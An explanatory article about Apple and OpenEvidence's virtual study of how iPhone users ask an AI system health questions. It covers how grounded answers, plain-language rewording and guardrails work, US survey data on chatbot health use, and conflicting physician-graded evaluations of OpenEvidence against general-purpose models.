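# The Apple Health AI Usage Study: Apple and OpenEvidence test how people use AI for health questions

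## What did Apple and OpenEvidence launch?

In the Apple Health AI Usage Study, American adults ask an AI system health questions on their iPhones and say what they think of the answers. Apple opened the study on Sunday 15 November 2026 with OpenEvidence, a company whose AI system answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*, covered the announcement from HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas. Apple calls the study "virtual", meaning that participants enrol, ask their questions, rate the answers and fill in surveys through an iPhone app (the study app) without visiting a clinic.

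OpenEvidence supplies the medical AI and Apple supplies the research app around it, according to Apple's launch press release. Landi (2026), in *Apple launches 200K-person study to examine how consumers use health AI*, describes a similar split. Apple also seems to shape the answers themselves. OpenEvidence gives full access only to healthcare professionals and writes in the language they are used to, and ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) reports that Apple uses its own technology to turn that material into plain answers. So if a participant misunderstands something, the cause could be OpenEvidence's medical content or Apple's rewording of it.

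Participants can ask everyday health questions, get plain-language explanations of complicated medical information, and follow links to the peer-reviewed sources behind each answer. OpenEvidence draws on established journals, including *Nature*, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Apple says the study app is not meant to diagnose or treat anything or to replace a doctor. The app also has guardrails that are supposed to catch certain worrying questions and direct the person to a clinician or other help.

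The study can enrol up to 200,000 people. Participants must be 21 or older, live in the United States and own an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features on its devices. The phone must run iOS 26 or later. Owners of the standard iPhone 15 cannot join because it does not support Apple Intelligence, although Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026) lists the requirement as "iPhone 15 or newer". Apple's release gives no end date, but Technopolis News reports that the study is planned to last more than 12 months, with monthly surveys.

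### What Apple wants to find out

Apple says it will examine what drives users' trust, the quality of the responses, comprehension (whether users can correctly say what an answer means and what it advises), and the everyday health actions people take after reading. It also wants to know whether answers become more relevant and easier to understand when the app can draw on a person's health data, and whether using the app helps people prepare for doctors' appointments.

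According to ICT&health's *Apple and OpenEvidence study AI's role in personal health* (2026), Apple puts much of its emphasis on the person who receives an AI's answer. Most assessments of medical AI check only whether the answer was right. But a correct answer can still mislead a reader who misses a qualification or mistakes a tentative finding for firm advice. For example, a patient might read that a drug "may reduce" the risk of a stroke and conclude that it will prevent one.

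Trust is the hardest of the four to interpret, because more of it is not always better. Patients need to trust answers that are right and doubt those that are wrong. John Brownstein, a Harvard Medical School professor and ABC News contributor, said of the launch that researchers need to learn whether people trust the answers "appropriately" and end up making better decisions. Apple's phrase, "what drives user trust", doesn't distinguish appropriate trust from misplaced trust. A list of journal citations might lead people who never open the links to trust wrong answers more, as well as right ones.

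Apple says the study is meant to inform the responsible design of health AI, both its own and the industry's. Sumbul Desai, a physician and Apple's vice president of Health and Fitness, called a dedicated study "the most thoughtful way to understand how people engage with, comprehend, and evaluate" such tools. Apple also has a commercial interest because, as Pifer Parduhn notes, it could use the findings in its own products, although it has announced no such product. The release includes an endorsement from Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter argues that companies now build and test AI for patients separately from AI for clinicians, and that conversations between patients and clinicians would go better if both used versions of the same trustworthy tools. Apple has no results yet that show whether they would.

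### Language models, grounded answers and HealthKit

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and write answers in ordinary language. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. These steps are repeated an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

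Likely wording is often true because so much of the training text is accurate, but it can also be false. For example, the training text will contain many dosing instructions but perhaps only a handful for a rarely prescribed drug. When someone asks about that drug's dose, the model can complete the familiar pattern with a plausible but wrong number, in a sentence as smooth as a correct one. An LLM's prose often lacks the hesitation or hedging that might show a person was guessing. Later training makes these errors rarer, but it does not make the model look up each fact before stating it.

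Apple concedes in its release that consumer health tools running on LLMs may at times give "incomplete or unclear" responses. This is a milder version of the problem, as Apple does not mention false responses. Incomplete answers can still be serious. For example, an accurate description of a painkiller that leaves out its interaction with a common blood thinner is dangerous for someone who takes both.

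OpenEvidence addresses this problem with grounded answers, meaning that the model writes from documents retrieved for the question and links to them. For the rare drug, the system would first look for a passage that gives the dose, and the model would then use that passage to write its answer. This should reduce invention, and the links give the reader a way to check the answer. The answer can still be wrong, because the search may turn up the wrong study or the model may overstate what a study found. A link shows only that a source exists, and someone without medical training may struggle to judge whether a journal article supports the sentence attached to it.

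The app can also use personal data from HealthKit, the iPhone's system for storing health information and sharing it with apps the owner has allowed to read it. HealthKit can hold measurements from the phone, a watch or other devices, along with records like lab results. Participants can choose whether to share data such as their resting heart rate, activity, sleep and lab results. ABC News gives the example of someone who asks how to improve their resting heart rate. With access to HealthKit, the app could base its answer on that person's readings instead of giving general recommendations.

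### Observational studies and randomised trials

The study Apple describes in its release is observational, meaning that researchers record what people do and what happens to them without assigning them to different treatments. Participants volunteer, choose their own questions and decide whether to share data. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance and compare the groups afterwards. Apple mentions no random assignment, though it could still run randomised comparisons inside the app.

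The difference matters for questions about causes. Suppose participants who share their HealthKit data, such as heart rate and lab results, rate the answers half a point higher on a five-point scale than participants who do not. The data may have improved the answers. But the participants who shared it may have trusted Apple more to begin with, or may have chronic conditions and more practice reading medical information, and either of these could produce the same gap. Enrolling 200,000 people would give a very precise estimate of the gap without making its cause any clearer.

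A randomised version would include only people who had agreed to share their data, and randomly choose which of them received answers that drew on it. The two groups would be similar on average in trust, health and experience, and in traits nobody had thought to measure. If their ratings differed by more than chance could plausibly explain, the researchers could attribute the difference to using the data.

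### How many Americans ask chatbots about health

Many American adults already ask chatbots the kind of question the study is about. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The most common reasons were getting health information quickly (28% of all adults) and working out what is causing symptoms (25%). One in five adults use chatbots to understand lab results, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

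Using AI for health questions is most common among younger adults and people with higher incomes. Among adults under 30, 44% do so, compared with 17% of those 65 and over. The share is 48% among people with upper incomes and 28% among those with lower incomes. College graduates are nearly twice as likely to use AI this way as people who did not go beyond high school.

Press accounts of the launch sometimes confused this figure with general chatbot use. ABC News wrote, citing Pew, that 35% of adults and about half of those under 30 "are already using AI chatbots". Pew Research Center (2026) puts the share of adults who use chatbots for any purpose at 51% in the detailed results of the June survey. The 35% is much closer to the figure for health use, which is probably what ABC meant. The two Pew figures imply that about two-thirds of chatbot users ask them health questions.

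Other polls give somewhat different totals, largely because the pollsters asked different questions:

- KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.
- Asked about the past year as a whole, 32% said they had turned to chatbots for health information, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), published in March.
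- A Gallup survey from late 2025 put the share who had used AI for health information or advice at 25%, as Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.
- In an October 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 22% said they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

These figures can't be read in date order as a growth curve, because the survey questions differed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that a quarter of adults or fewer used chatbots for medical advice. Four months later Pew reported 34%, but by then it was offering respondents eight specific reasons, so a person who would not call a question about a lab result "medical advice" could now say yes to it. KFF's rise from 17% to 29% is better evidence of growth, because it tracks monthly use at both dates.

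In Pew's June survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and only 5% called it not too helpful or not at all helpful. They were more divided about sharing their personal health information with a chatbot, which could affect how many participants give the study app access to HealthKit. While 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing it, 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

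People can also find an answer helpful without trusting it. Among people in the Gallup survey who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, a third trusted the information (only 4% strongly), a third distrusted it and the rest were neutral. More people are confident in their own judgement. KFF found that 56% of adults feel at least somewhat confident that they can tell true from false health information from a chatbot, rising to 69% among those who use AI for health at least monthly. None of these polls tested whether confident people were better at telling the difference.

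Most of Gallup's recent users treat AI as an addition to medical care, with 59% saying they use it to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards. But 14% said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults. That figure calls for caution because West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, estimates that just over 66 million people have used AI for health information, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

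## How does the app turn a question into an answer?

Suppose a participant wants to lower their resting heart rate, the number of heartbeats per minute while the body is at rest. ABC News used this example at the launch, and a sensible answer depends partly on who is asking. The participant may not need to type the question, since an image of the app in GadgetBond's *Apple launches Health AI Study with OpenEvidence* (2026) shows suggested health questions, along with an AI-generated summary of the person's health metrics and sources from the peer-reviewed literature.

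At least part of the work then happens away from the phone. According to Technopolis News, Apple says that it anonymises data before it reaches a third-party cloud provider, and that OpenEvidence deletes each query and response within 24 hours. Since OpenEvidence has responses to delete, its system presumably writes some kind of answer before Apple's software turns the material into plain language. In its release, Apple doesn't name any models or explain where its own software runs. The app requires a phone that supports Apple Intelligence, and some Apple Intelligence models run on the phone, but that doesn't show that the study app uses them.

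### Retrieval-augmented generation

The method behind OpenEvidence's grounded answers is called retrieval-augmented generation. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, explains the idea in a *Forbes* profile that OpenEvidence posts on its website. Nadler's model, he says, "can answer with an open book, as opposed to a closed book". A typical system of this kind works as follows:

1. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts a library of articles into short passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
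2. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector too.
3. The system compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*. A common measure is cosine similarity, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as the meanings diverge. Many systems also match keywords, and use another model to re-rank the best candidates.
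4. The system puts the top few passages into the LLM's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages and mark which one supports each statement.
5. The LLM writes the answer, and software turns its source marks into links.

OpenEvidence may do some of this differently, since public accounts give little detail about how its search ranks passages. In any system of this type, though, the LLM writes by picking one probable token after another. Including the passage in the input makes wording that agrees with it much more probable, but the model can still depart from it.

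The search can also pick the wrong passage. For example, a library might contain a trial of exercise in inactive adults and a trial of a drug that slows the heart in patients with heart failure. Both are about lowering resting heart rate, so both might score highly, with 0.84 for the exercise trial and 0.87 for the drug trial (invented scores). The system would then rank the drug trial first, although it is of little use to a healthy 35-year-old. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning, but not whether the patients in a trial resemble the person asking or whether the trial was any good.

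A participant's choice of words could make this worse. A doctor might ask about "sinus tachycardia", a fast but regular heartbeat, while a lay user might write that their heart "keeps going mad at night". Embedding models are fairly good at matching different words with similar meanings, but the doctor's phrase is much closer to the language of a journal article.

Sometimes the library holds no good passage, and a well-built system should then tell the user. The *Forbes* profile gives an example from OpenEvidence's early days. When someone asked the chatbot about vaccines and a new Covid variant, it answered that "specific studies on this variant are limited" and summarised related studies from February and May 2023, with citations. This answer is useful to a doctor, but any later changes to the text must keep the statement that studies are limited.

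### Training on journals and retrieving from them

ABC News describes OpenEvidence as "trained on" sources like medical journals that other AI platforms may not have. According to a June *New York Times* article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), the company trained its models exclusively on medical journals and other high-quality research. Training differs from retrieval, although the two can work together.

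Training on an article slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, which also reflect every other document in the training data. The model keeps no record of which article a given sentence draws on, and it learns nothing from newer articles until the developers train it again. Retrieval gives the model the article's text when someone asks a question, without changing those numbers. The system can therefore link to the article, and it can use one published last week.

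OpenEvidence seems to do both. SiliconANGLE's *Healthcare AI startup OpenEvidence raises $250M at $12B valuation* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence's models write responses using clinical data from partnerships with medical journals and associations. In its App Store listing, the company promises doctors that every answer is "always sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature".

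When a participant follows a link, it can lead to the text the model used if the model took the statement from a retrieved passage. If the statement came from training, there is no such text to link to, so any link can at best lead to a source that happens to agree. ABC News reports Apple as saying that the app will answer "only using trusted medical research". Retrieval makes that more likely but can't guarantee it, because the model can always use something it learned in training.

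### The conductor

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenEvidence has several models, each focused on a clinical subspecialty, and a "conductor" AI that analyses every prompt and sends it to the model best suited to answer. *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, published by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, credits OpenEvidence's reliability partly to a group of specialised models.

OpenEvidence has said more about building such specialists for cancer than for any other field. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* reports that the company has been working with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes cancer treatment guidelines, to train a model to reason about cancer "in very specific clinical contexts". That system now includes the network's treatment algorithms, and OpenEvidence is adding a knowledge base from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, according to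 Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* (2026).

A conductor has to choose a specialty before anyone knows what is wrong. It would probably send the heart-rate question to a cardiology model, if there is one, and that would be fine for most people. But an overactive thyroid gland can also raise the heart rate, and a model for hormonal disorders might be better at detecting this. The participant hasn't mentioned their thyroid, so nothing in the prompt suggests using that model. Nadler seems aware of this difficulty. He told Fierce Healthcare that the hard part is getting the specialist AIs "to collaborate on a real patient case", and says he wants to combine many of them so that they work like a full care team.

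All of these accounts describe the product OpenEvidence offers to doctors. Apple's release refers only to "medically grounded AI technology developed by OpenEvidence", so the study app may use the conductor and all the specialist models, a single model, or something the company built for the study.

### From medical prose to plain language

A doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into OpenEvidence gets a summary of the most likely diagnoses, then a list of others that are "most important not to miss", according to the Miami Herald. Each comes with links to research articles. Someone has to decide how much of this to show lay users. A list of rare but dangerous conditions could badly frighten a person who only wanted to get fitter, but leaving it out would remove the part of the answer that might send the occasional seriously ill person to a doctor.

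Apple describes the answers as complex medical information in "approachable language". ABC News reports that Apple technology does the rewording, but Apple's release doesn't mention that technology. So it isn't clear whether Apple's software rewords a finished answer from OpenEvidence or writes a new one from OpenEvidence's material.

An invented trial shows how the answer to the heart-rate question could go wrong at this stage. Suppose the search finds a study in which 120 inactive adults without heart disease cycled three times a week for 12 weeks, and their resting heart rate fell by an average of five beats a minute. OpenEvidence's model accurately writes, "In inactive adults without heart disease, regular cycling may lower resting heart rate by about five beats per minute." The plain version then overstates the finding: "Cycling three times a week will lower your resting heart rate by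 five beats a minute."

The new sentence is much easier to read, but it leaves out three facts about the trial and changes "may" to "will". The trial enrolled only inactive people, so someone who already runs every day may see little change. It excluded people with heart disease, who might need medical advice before they start training. The improvement of five beats was an average, so some participants improved by less or not at all. The link still leads to the same trial, so the answer looks as well supported as before.

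A citation may also not support a claim even when the answer hasn't simplified the research. Suppose the answer adds that sleeping longer also lowers the resting heart rate, and cites the same cycling trial. The researchers recorded how long people slept but never tested whether more sleep made a difference. A participant who follows the link finds a real journal article on the right subject, and would have to read the methods section to discover that it doesn't support the claim. The Miami Herald notes that AI has sometimes failed to summarise research papers accurately. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that people disagree about how well OpenEvidence does.

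A doctor has a reasonable chance of catching either error, since they know roughly how exercise affects the heart and in which people. OpenEvidence relies on this, describing clinical tools in a blog post quoted by TechTarget as "an aid to clinical judgment rather than a substitute for it". Most participants in the study will lack clinical judgement, so they could miss an error that a doctor would easily correct.

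### The same question with personal readings

Without personal data, the app can give only general advice about resting heart rate, such as building up aerobic exercise and not smoking. Suppose the participant shares their HealthKit data, which in this invented example shows that their resting heart rate averaged 66 beats per minute in August and 78 in October. They slept about seven hours a night in both months, and their activity hardly changed.

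The participant wanted to know how to lower their heart rate, but they may first need to find out why it has risen by 12 beats in two months. Neither their sleep nor their activity offers an obvious reason. If they have also shared a recent lab result showing low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, anaemia becomes a plausible explanation, because the heart may beat faster when the blood carries less oxygen. A good answer would tell them to see a doctor about the cause before they take up cycling.

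Whether the app could produce that answer depends on when it adds the readings. If it adds them to the question before the search, OpenEvidence's system can look for passages on what makes a resting heart rate climb. If Apple's software adds them only at the end, while writing the plain version, the search would still return the cycling trial, and the participant would get ordinary exercise advice with their own numbers in it. That advice would feel personal but be no more useful than general advice, and could be worse if it made the participant trust it more. Apple doesn't say in its release which way the app works. The image in GadgetBond confirms that the app summarises a person's metrics, but either design could produce a summary.

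Shared data can also mislead by being incomplete. If someone shares their heart rate but not their lab results, the app would lack the most useful clue to why their heart rate rose. The data may also leave out a decongestant they're taking for a cold, which can speed up the heart. Devices make measurement errors too, and a looser watch strap might produce an apparent change. A doctor would ask about these things, and the app could too, but Apple's release doesn't mention follow-up questions.

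### Guardrails

Apple's release doesn't list the "certain concerning questions" that the guardrails are meant to detect, or give figures on how often the guardrails catch them. Technopolis News says more broadly that the app directs users to "specific providers" whenever a question concerns a medical issue. Apple's narrower description is probably more reliable, because almost any question to a health app concerns a medical issue and Apple doesn't promise that the app will name a provider.

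A common way to build a guardrail is to have a separate model score each message for risk and step in when the score passes a threshold. In choosing that threshold, the developers have to trade off false alerts against missed emergencies. For example, if 50 out of 10,000 questions described an emergency, a guardrail that caught 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flagged 2% of the other questions would raise 45 correct alerts and 199 false ones. More than four in five alerts would be false, and participants might learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alerts, but the guardrail would then miss more emergencies than the five it already misses.

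OpenAI's comparable health feature has had trouble with this. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that, in a test on 60 clinical scenarios, the feature missed about 52% of the cases that physicians classified as emergencies. It also sometimes referred users to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in low-risk scenarios, yet failed to when users described plans to harm themselves. OpenAI's feature is a different system, so these results can't be applied to Apple's app, but they show that such checks in a health chatbot can fail when users need them most.

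A guardrail that checks only the question could miss warning signs in the participant's data. In the heart-rate example, it should let "How can I lower my resting heart rate?" through because the question is harmless, even though the participant's heart rate has jumped and their haemoglobin is low. Apple's release mentions concerning questions but not concerning readings, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would catch this. A guardrail that scores each message separately could also miss a concerning combination, such as when someone asks about their heart rate and, three messages later, about feeling faint on the stairs.

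### Preparing for a doctor's visit

Apple says health AI "can potentially help" participants prepare to see their own doctors, which the study will explore. Technopolis News presents this preparation as one of the uses of shared HealthKit data. Neither says what the participant would get, which could be a summary of their readings, a list of questions to ask, an explanation of a likely diagnosis or an ordinary answer that they remember at the appointment.

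A short summary of the data would be more useful to the doctor than a diagnosis from the app. In the invented case, the summary might list a rise in resting heart rate from 66 to 78 between August and October, little change in sleep or activity, and a recent low haemoglobin result. The doctor can check all of this in a minute and draw their own conclusions. If the app instead convinces the patient that they have anaemia, the doctor may have to spend part of a short appointment working out where the idea came from and whether it is right. As ICT&health notes, patients may already arrive with detailed explanations from AI systems outside the healthcare organisation, and it is not well understood whether these help or add uncertainty.

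Apple's Sumbul Desai told ABC News that clear, medically grounded information can leave people "feeling more prepared, informed, and confident" when they see their doctor. A patient could also feel this way after reading a wrong answer, so to find out whether the preparation worked, Apple would need details of the visit, such as whether the patient raised the right symptoms or the doctor found the summary accurate.

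### Rating the answer

Finally, the participant can rate the answer. Participants are the best judges of whether an answer was clear and covered what they wanted to know, but they can't mark it down for omitting a condition they didn't know about. In the cycling example, the misleading plain version might well get a higher rating than the accurate one because it is shorter and more definite.

A low rating is also hard to trace to its cause. The search may have found the wrong trial, OpenEvidence's model may have misread the right one, or the plain version may have left something out, and the participant sees only the final text. To find the cause, researchers would need to compare the retrieved passages, OpenEvidence's answer and the version on the screen. OpenEvidence deletes its copy of the query and response within a day, so this comparison would depend on what Apple keeps.

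## How good are OpenEvidence's answers?

The study app is too new for anyone to have published a test of its answers. Researchers have tested the product OpenEvidence offers to doctors, with conflicting results. In June 2026 one team ranked OpenEvidence below the leading general-purpose models (LLMs built for all uses, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini), and another ranked it above them. A third team found fewer potentially harmful recommendations from OpenEvidence and similar clinical tools than from general-purpose models.

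### The *Nature Medicine* study

Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published the unfavourable ranking in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool for clinicians, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

One part of the comparison used 500 questions from MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini answered 97.4% correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. GPT and Claude also beat OpenEvidence, and UpToDate came last with 88.4%. Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence was 39 questions, too many to be explained by chance. But the lead may be partly due to contamination, which would mean that Gemini's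 training data included the questions and answers.

Another 500 prompts came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from realistic conversations about health. The AI system writes the next reply, and a grader checks it against criteria that physicians helped prepare for that conversation, such as whether the reply mentions a warning sign. GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

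GPT had two possible advantages on HealthBench. OpenAI, its maker, designed the test, and GPT was also one of the three graders, along with Gemini and Claude, whose majority vote decided the scores. In the first draft of the paper, an older OpenAI model did all the grading. The *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that one of the journal's reviewers objected to this "epistemic circularity" and thought that moving to three graders reduced the problem without removing it. The researchers agreed that readers should treat the HealthBench scores as supplementary.

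The researchers treat a test they added during peer review as their main evidence. It used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT during ordinary work. The questions had never been public, so the AI systems were much less likely to have been trained on them. Twelve US clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three scoring each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The test also included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

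Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, averaged 3.24, about the same as AI Overviews, a free search engine feature, which averaged 3.27. UpToDate averaged 3.17. The graders often differed by a point on individual answers, but all twelve ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. They also sorted the graders' written comments on low-scoring answers, and those results are a bit less reassuring. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but also for 12 of the 33 complaints that an answer had left out safety-critical information, compared with four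 each for GPT and Claude and two for Gemini. Comments were optional, so these counts aren't error rates.

### A comparison using questions from OpenEvidence's users

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers whether they would run a new head-to-head comparison, according to the STAT News article *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). Within about two more weeks, the group posted a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Jean Feng is an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and the co-authors work there and at Harvard, Stanford and the University of Washington.

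Their benchmark, Real-POCQi, consists of 620 questions that physicians typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June. An LLM lightly reworded each question to protect privacy. The researchers collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and 149 practising US physicians compared the answers two at a time, without knowing which system wrote which. Where possible, the physicians judged questions in their own specialty.

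For each pair, the physicians said which answer was better on five measures, or called the two about equal. The main result is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that won 45 of 100 comparisons, lost 20 and tied 35 would have a win difference of 25%. OpenEvidence led on every measure:

- accuracy: 24.7%
- verifiability (how easy the answer is to check): 26.2%
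- clinical utility: 29.6%
- completeness: 30.9%
- source quality: 38.8%

On accuracy, Claude and Gemini came out roughly even, at −1.5% and −2.1%, while GPT trailed at −21.1%.

A win difference of 24.7% measures how much more often graders preferred OpenEvidence's answer to a rival's than the reverse, not how much more often OpenEvidence was right. Even against GPT, its weakest rival, the graders judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and they saw no real difference in about 40%. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy falls to 9.6%. Because the graders were comparing answers, these figures don't show how many answers were wrong.

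Feng and colleagues checked several ways the result might be misleading. Graders tend to favour longer answers, but OpenEvidence also led on accuracy when its answer was the shorter of the two. Physicians with OpenEvidence accounts might prefer the style they are used to. They did favour its answers more strongly on accuracy (33.8%), but physicians without accounts favoured them too (22.6%). Among the third or so of graders who saw the answers with their citations, OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability rose to 59.7%, though the citation style may have revealed which answer was OpenEvidence's.

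The company's involvement is harder to correct for. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. However, none of the authors is affiliated with the company, Feng ran a pre-specified analysis without knowing which system was which, and the team has published the questions, answers and ratings.

The response rate was also very low. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. This leaves a lot of room for selection bias, since the physicians who responded may differ from those who didn't. For example, physicians who like AI tools that read like a journal article might be more willing to spend an hour judging them. Matching graders to questions by specialty doesn't correct this bias.

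### Why the rankings differ

The NYU team's physician-graded test and Feng's look similar, but differ in most of the details that could affect the result:

| | NYU team | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU clinicians using an internal GPT | Physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
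| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser, February 2026 | Programming interface, June 2026 |
| Result for OpenEvidence | Behind all three | Ahead of all three |

Changes in the general-purpose models can't explain the reversal. Both tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other. Feng's team also used newer versions of GPT and Claude, which should, if anything, have made the comparison harder for OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June. The timing was even less favourable to it on MedQA and HealthBench, because the NYU team seems to have collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025, five months before querying the general-purpose models.

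How the NYU team accessed OpenEvidence may also have affected the results. OpenEvidence gave them no programming interface (API), so they typed every question into its website, where hidden instructions or length limits can change an answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested some clinical products both by hand and through APIs, and the products did worse by hand wherever the two could be compared. Most of the manual tests came earlier, though, so updates to the products could explain some of the difference.

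Doctors who use several AI tools learn what each is good at and choose between them accordingly, so questions sampled from OpenEvidence's users may suit OpenEvidence, just as questions sampled from a hospital's GPT may suit general-purpose models. Oermann told STAT that the NYU questions were short, while those in Feng's study were far longer. That doesn't fit well with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues print, none of which is longer than a sentence.

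Both teams used HealthBench, which offers a partial check because its questions come from OpenAI rather than from hospital staff or OpenEvidence's users. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored more than 25 percentage points below GPT. When Feng's physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, they preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, although its lead on accuracy fell to 14.1%. The smaller lead suggests that using its own users' questions helped OpenEvidence in the main test. But it still came first, so the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation.

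The results may differ because of how the answers were graded. A fixed list of criteria rewards a reply for covering what the list's writers expected, whereas a physician comparing two answers can reward something that isn't on the list. The evidence that AI graders simply prefer answers like their own is mixed. When Feng's team had the three general-purpose models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, but the AI rankings generally matched the physicians' on which system was best and differed mostly in the order of the others.

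AI graders may be worse at giving absolute scores than at choosing between two answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which different LLMs showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, though each was consistent with itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses Feng's 620 questions to examine the tendency of eight models to favour their own work.

OpenEvidence and the best general-purpose models of early to mid-2026 were probably fairly close on physicians' questions, and their order probably depended on which questions the researchers picked and how they scored the answers. The NYU physicians scored OpenEvidence 0.38 points below Gemini on a four-point scale, and Feng's physicians often couldn't say which system's answers were better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and OpenEvidence launched new ones in September, so neither study's ranking describes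 the current products.

### OpenEvidence's objections

OpenEvidence publicly accused the *Nature Medicine* paper's authors of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". Spichak reports that it also wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology.

The conflict-of-interest charge concerns an AI system that NYU was developing for its own clinicians. OpenEvidence says the authors asked for API access to power this competing product, and that after it refused, "this paper coincidentally appeared". Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the university and the journal require.

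The dates are evidence against the suggestion that the paper was a sudden act of revenge. The team first queried OpenEvidence in September 2025 and submitted the paper on 1 December, more than six months before publication. But nobody has said publicly when NYU asked for access, so it's unclear whether a refusal came first. Even if it did, researchers who wanted access for a competing product could still run a fair test. But readers would then have good reason to want the request disclosed, much as they would want to know who paid Feng's graders.

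OpenEvidence's main objection to the methods is contamination. Nadler told STAT that the NYU team had compared a model that had trained on the test answers with one that "has made the active choice not to". He and Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, also argue that HealthBench may favour its maker's models. These are reasonable objections to the MedQA and HealthBench scores, and the journal's reviewers had raised them too.

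They don't explain the result on the 100 private questions. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers hadn't been open about how they selected those questions. UpToDate called the sample "limited" and "non-reproducible". The researchers have published the scoring rubric but only some of the questions, so this test is much harder to check than Feng's.

Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that the 100 real questions were the most convincing part of the study. Rodman thought the paper, despite its limits, fitted with much of the earlier research. He is also a senior author of *First, do NOHARM*, in which the clinical tools did better. Ghassemi wasn't surprised that general-purpose models won, but suggested that asking physicians for an overall view of an answer favours models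 that write fluently. If so, part of their lead came from style, though style has some value to a doctor with two minutes to read an answer.

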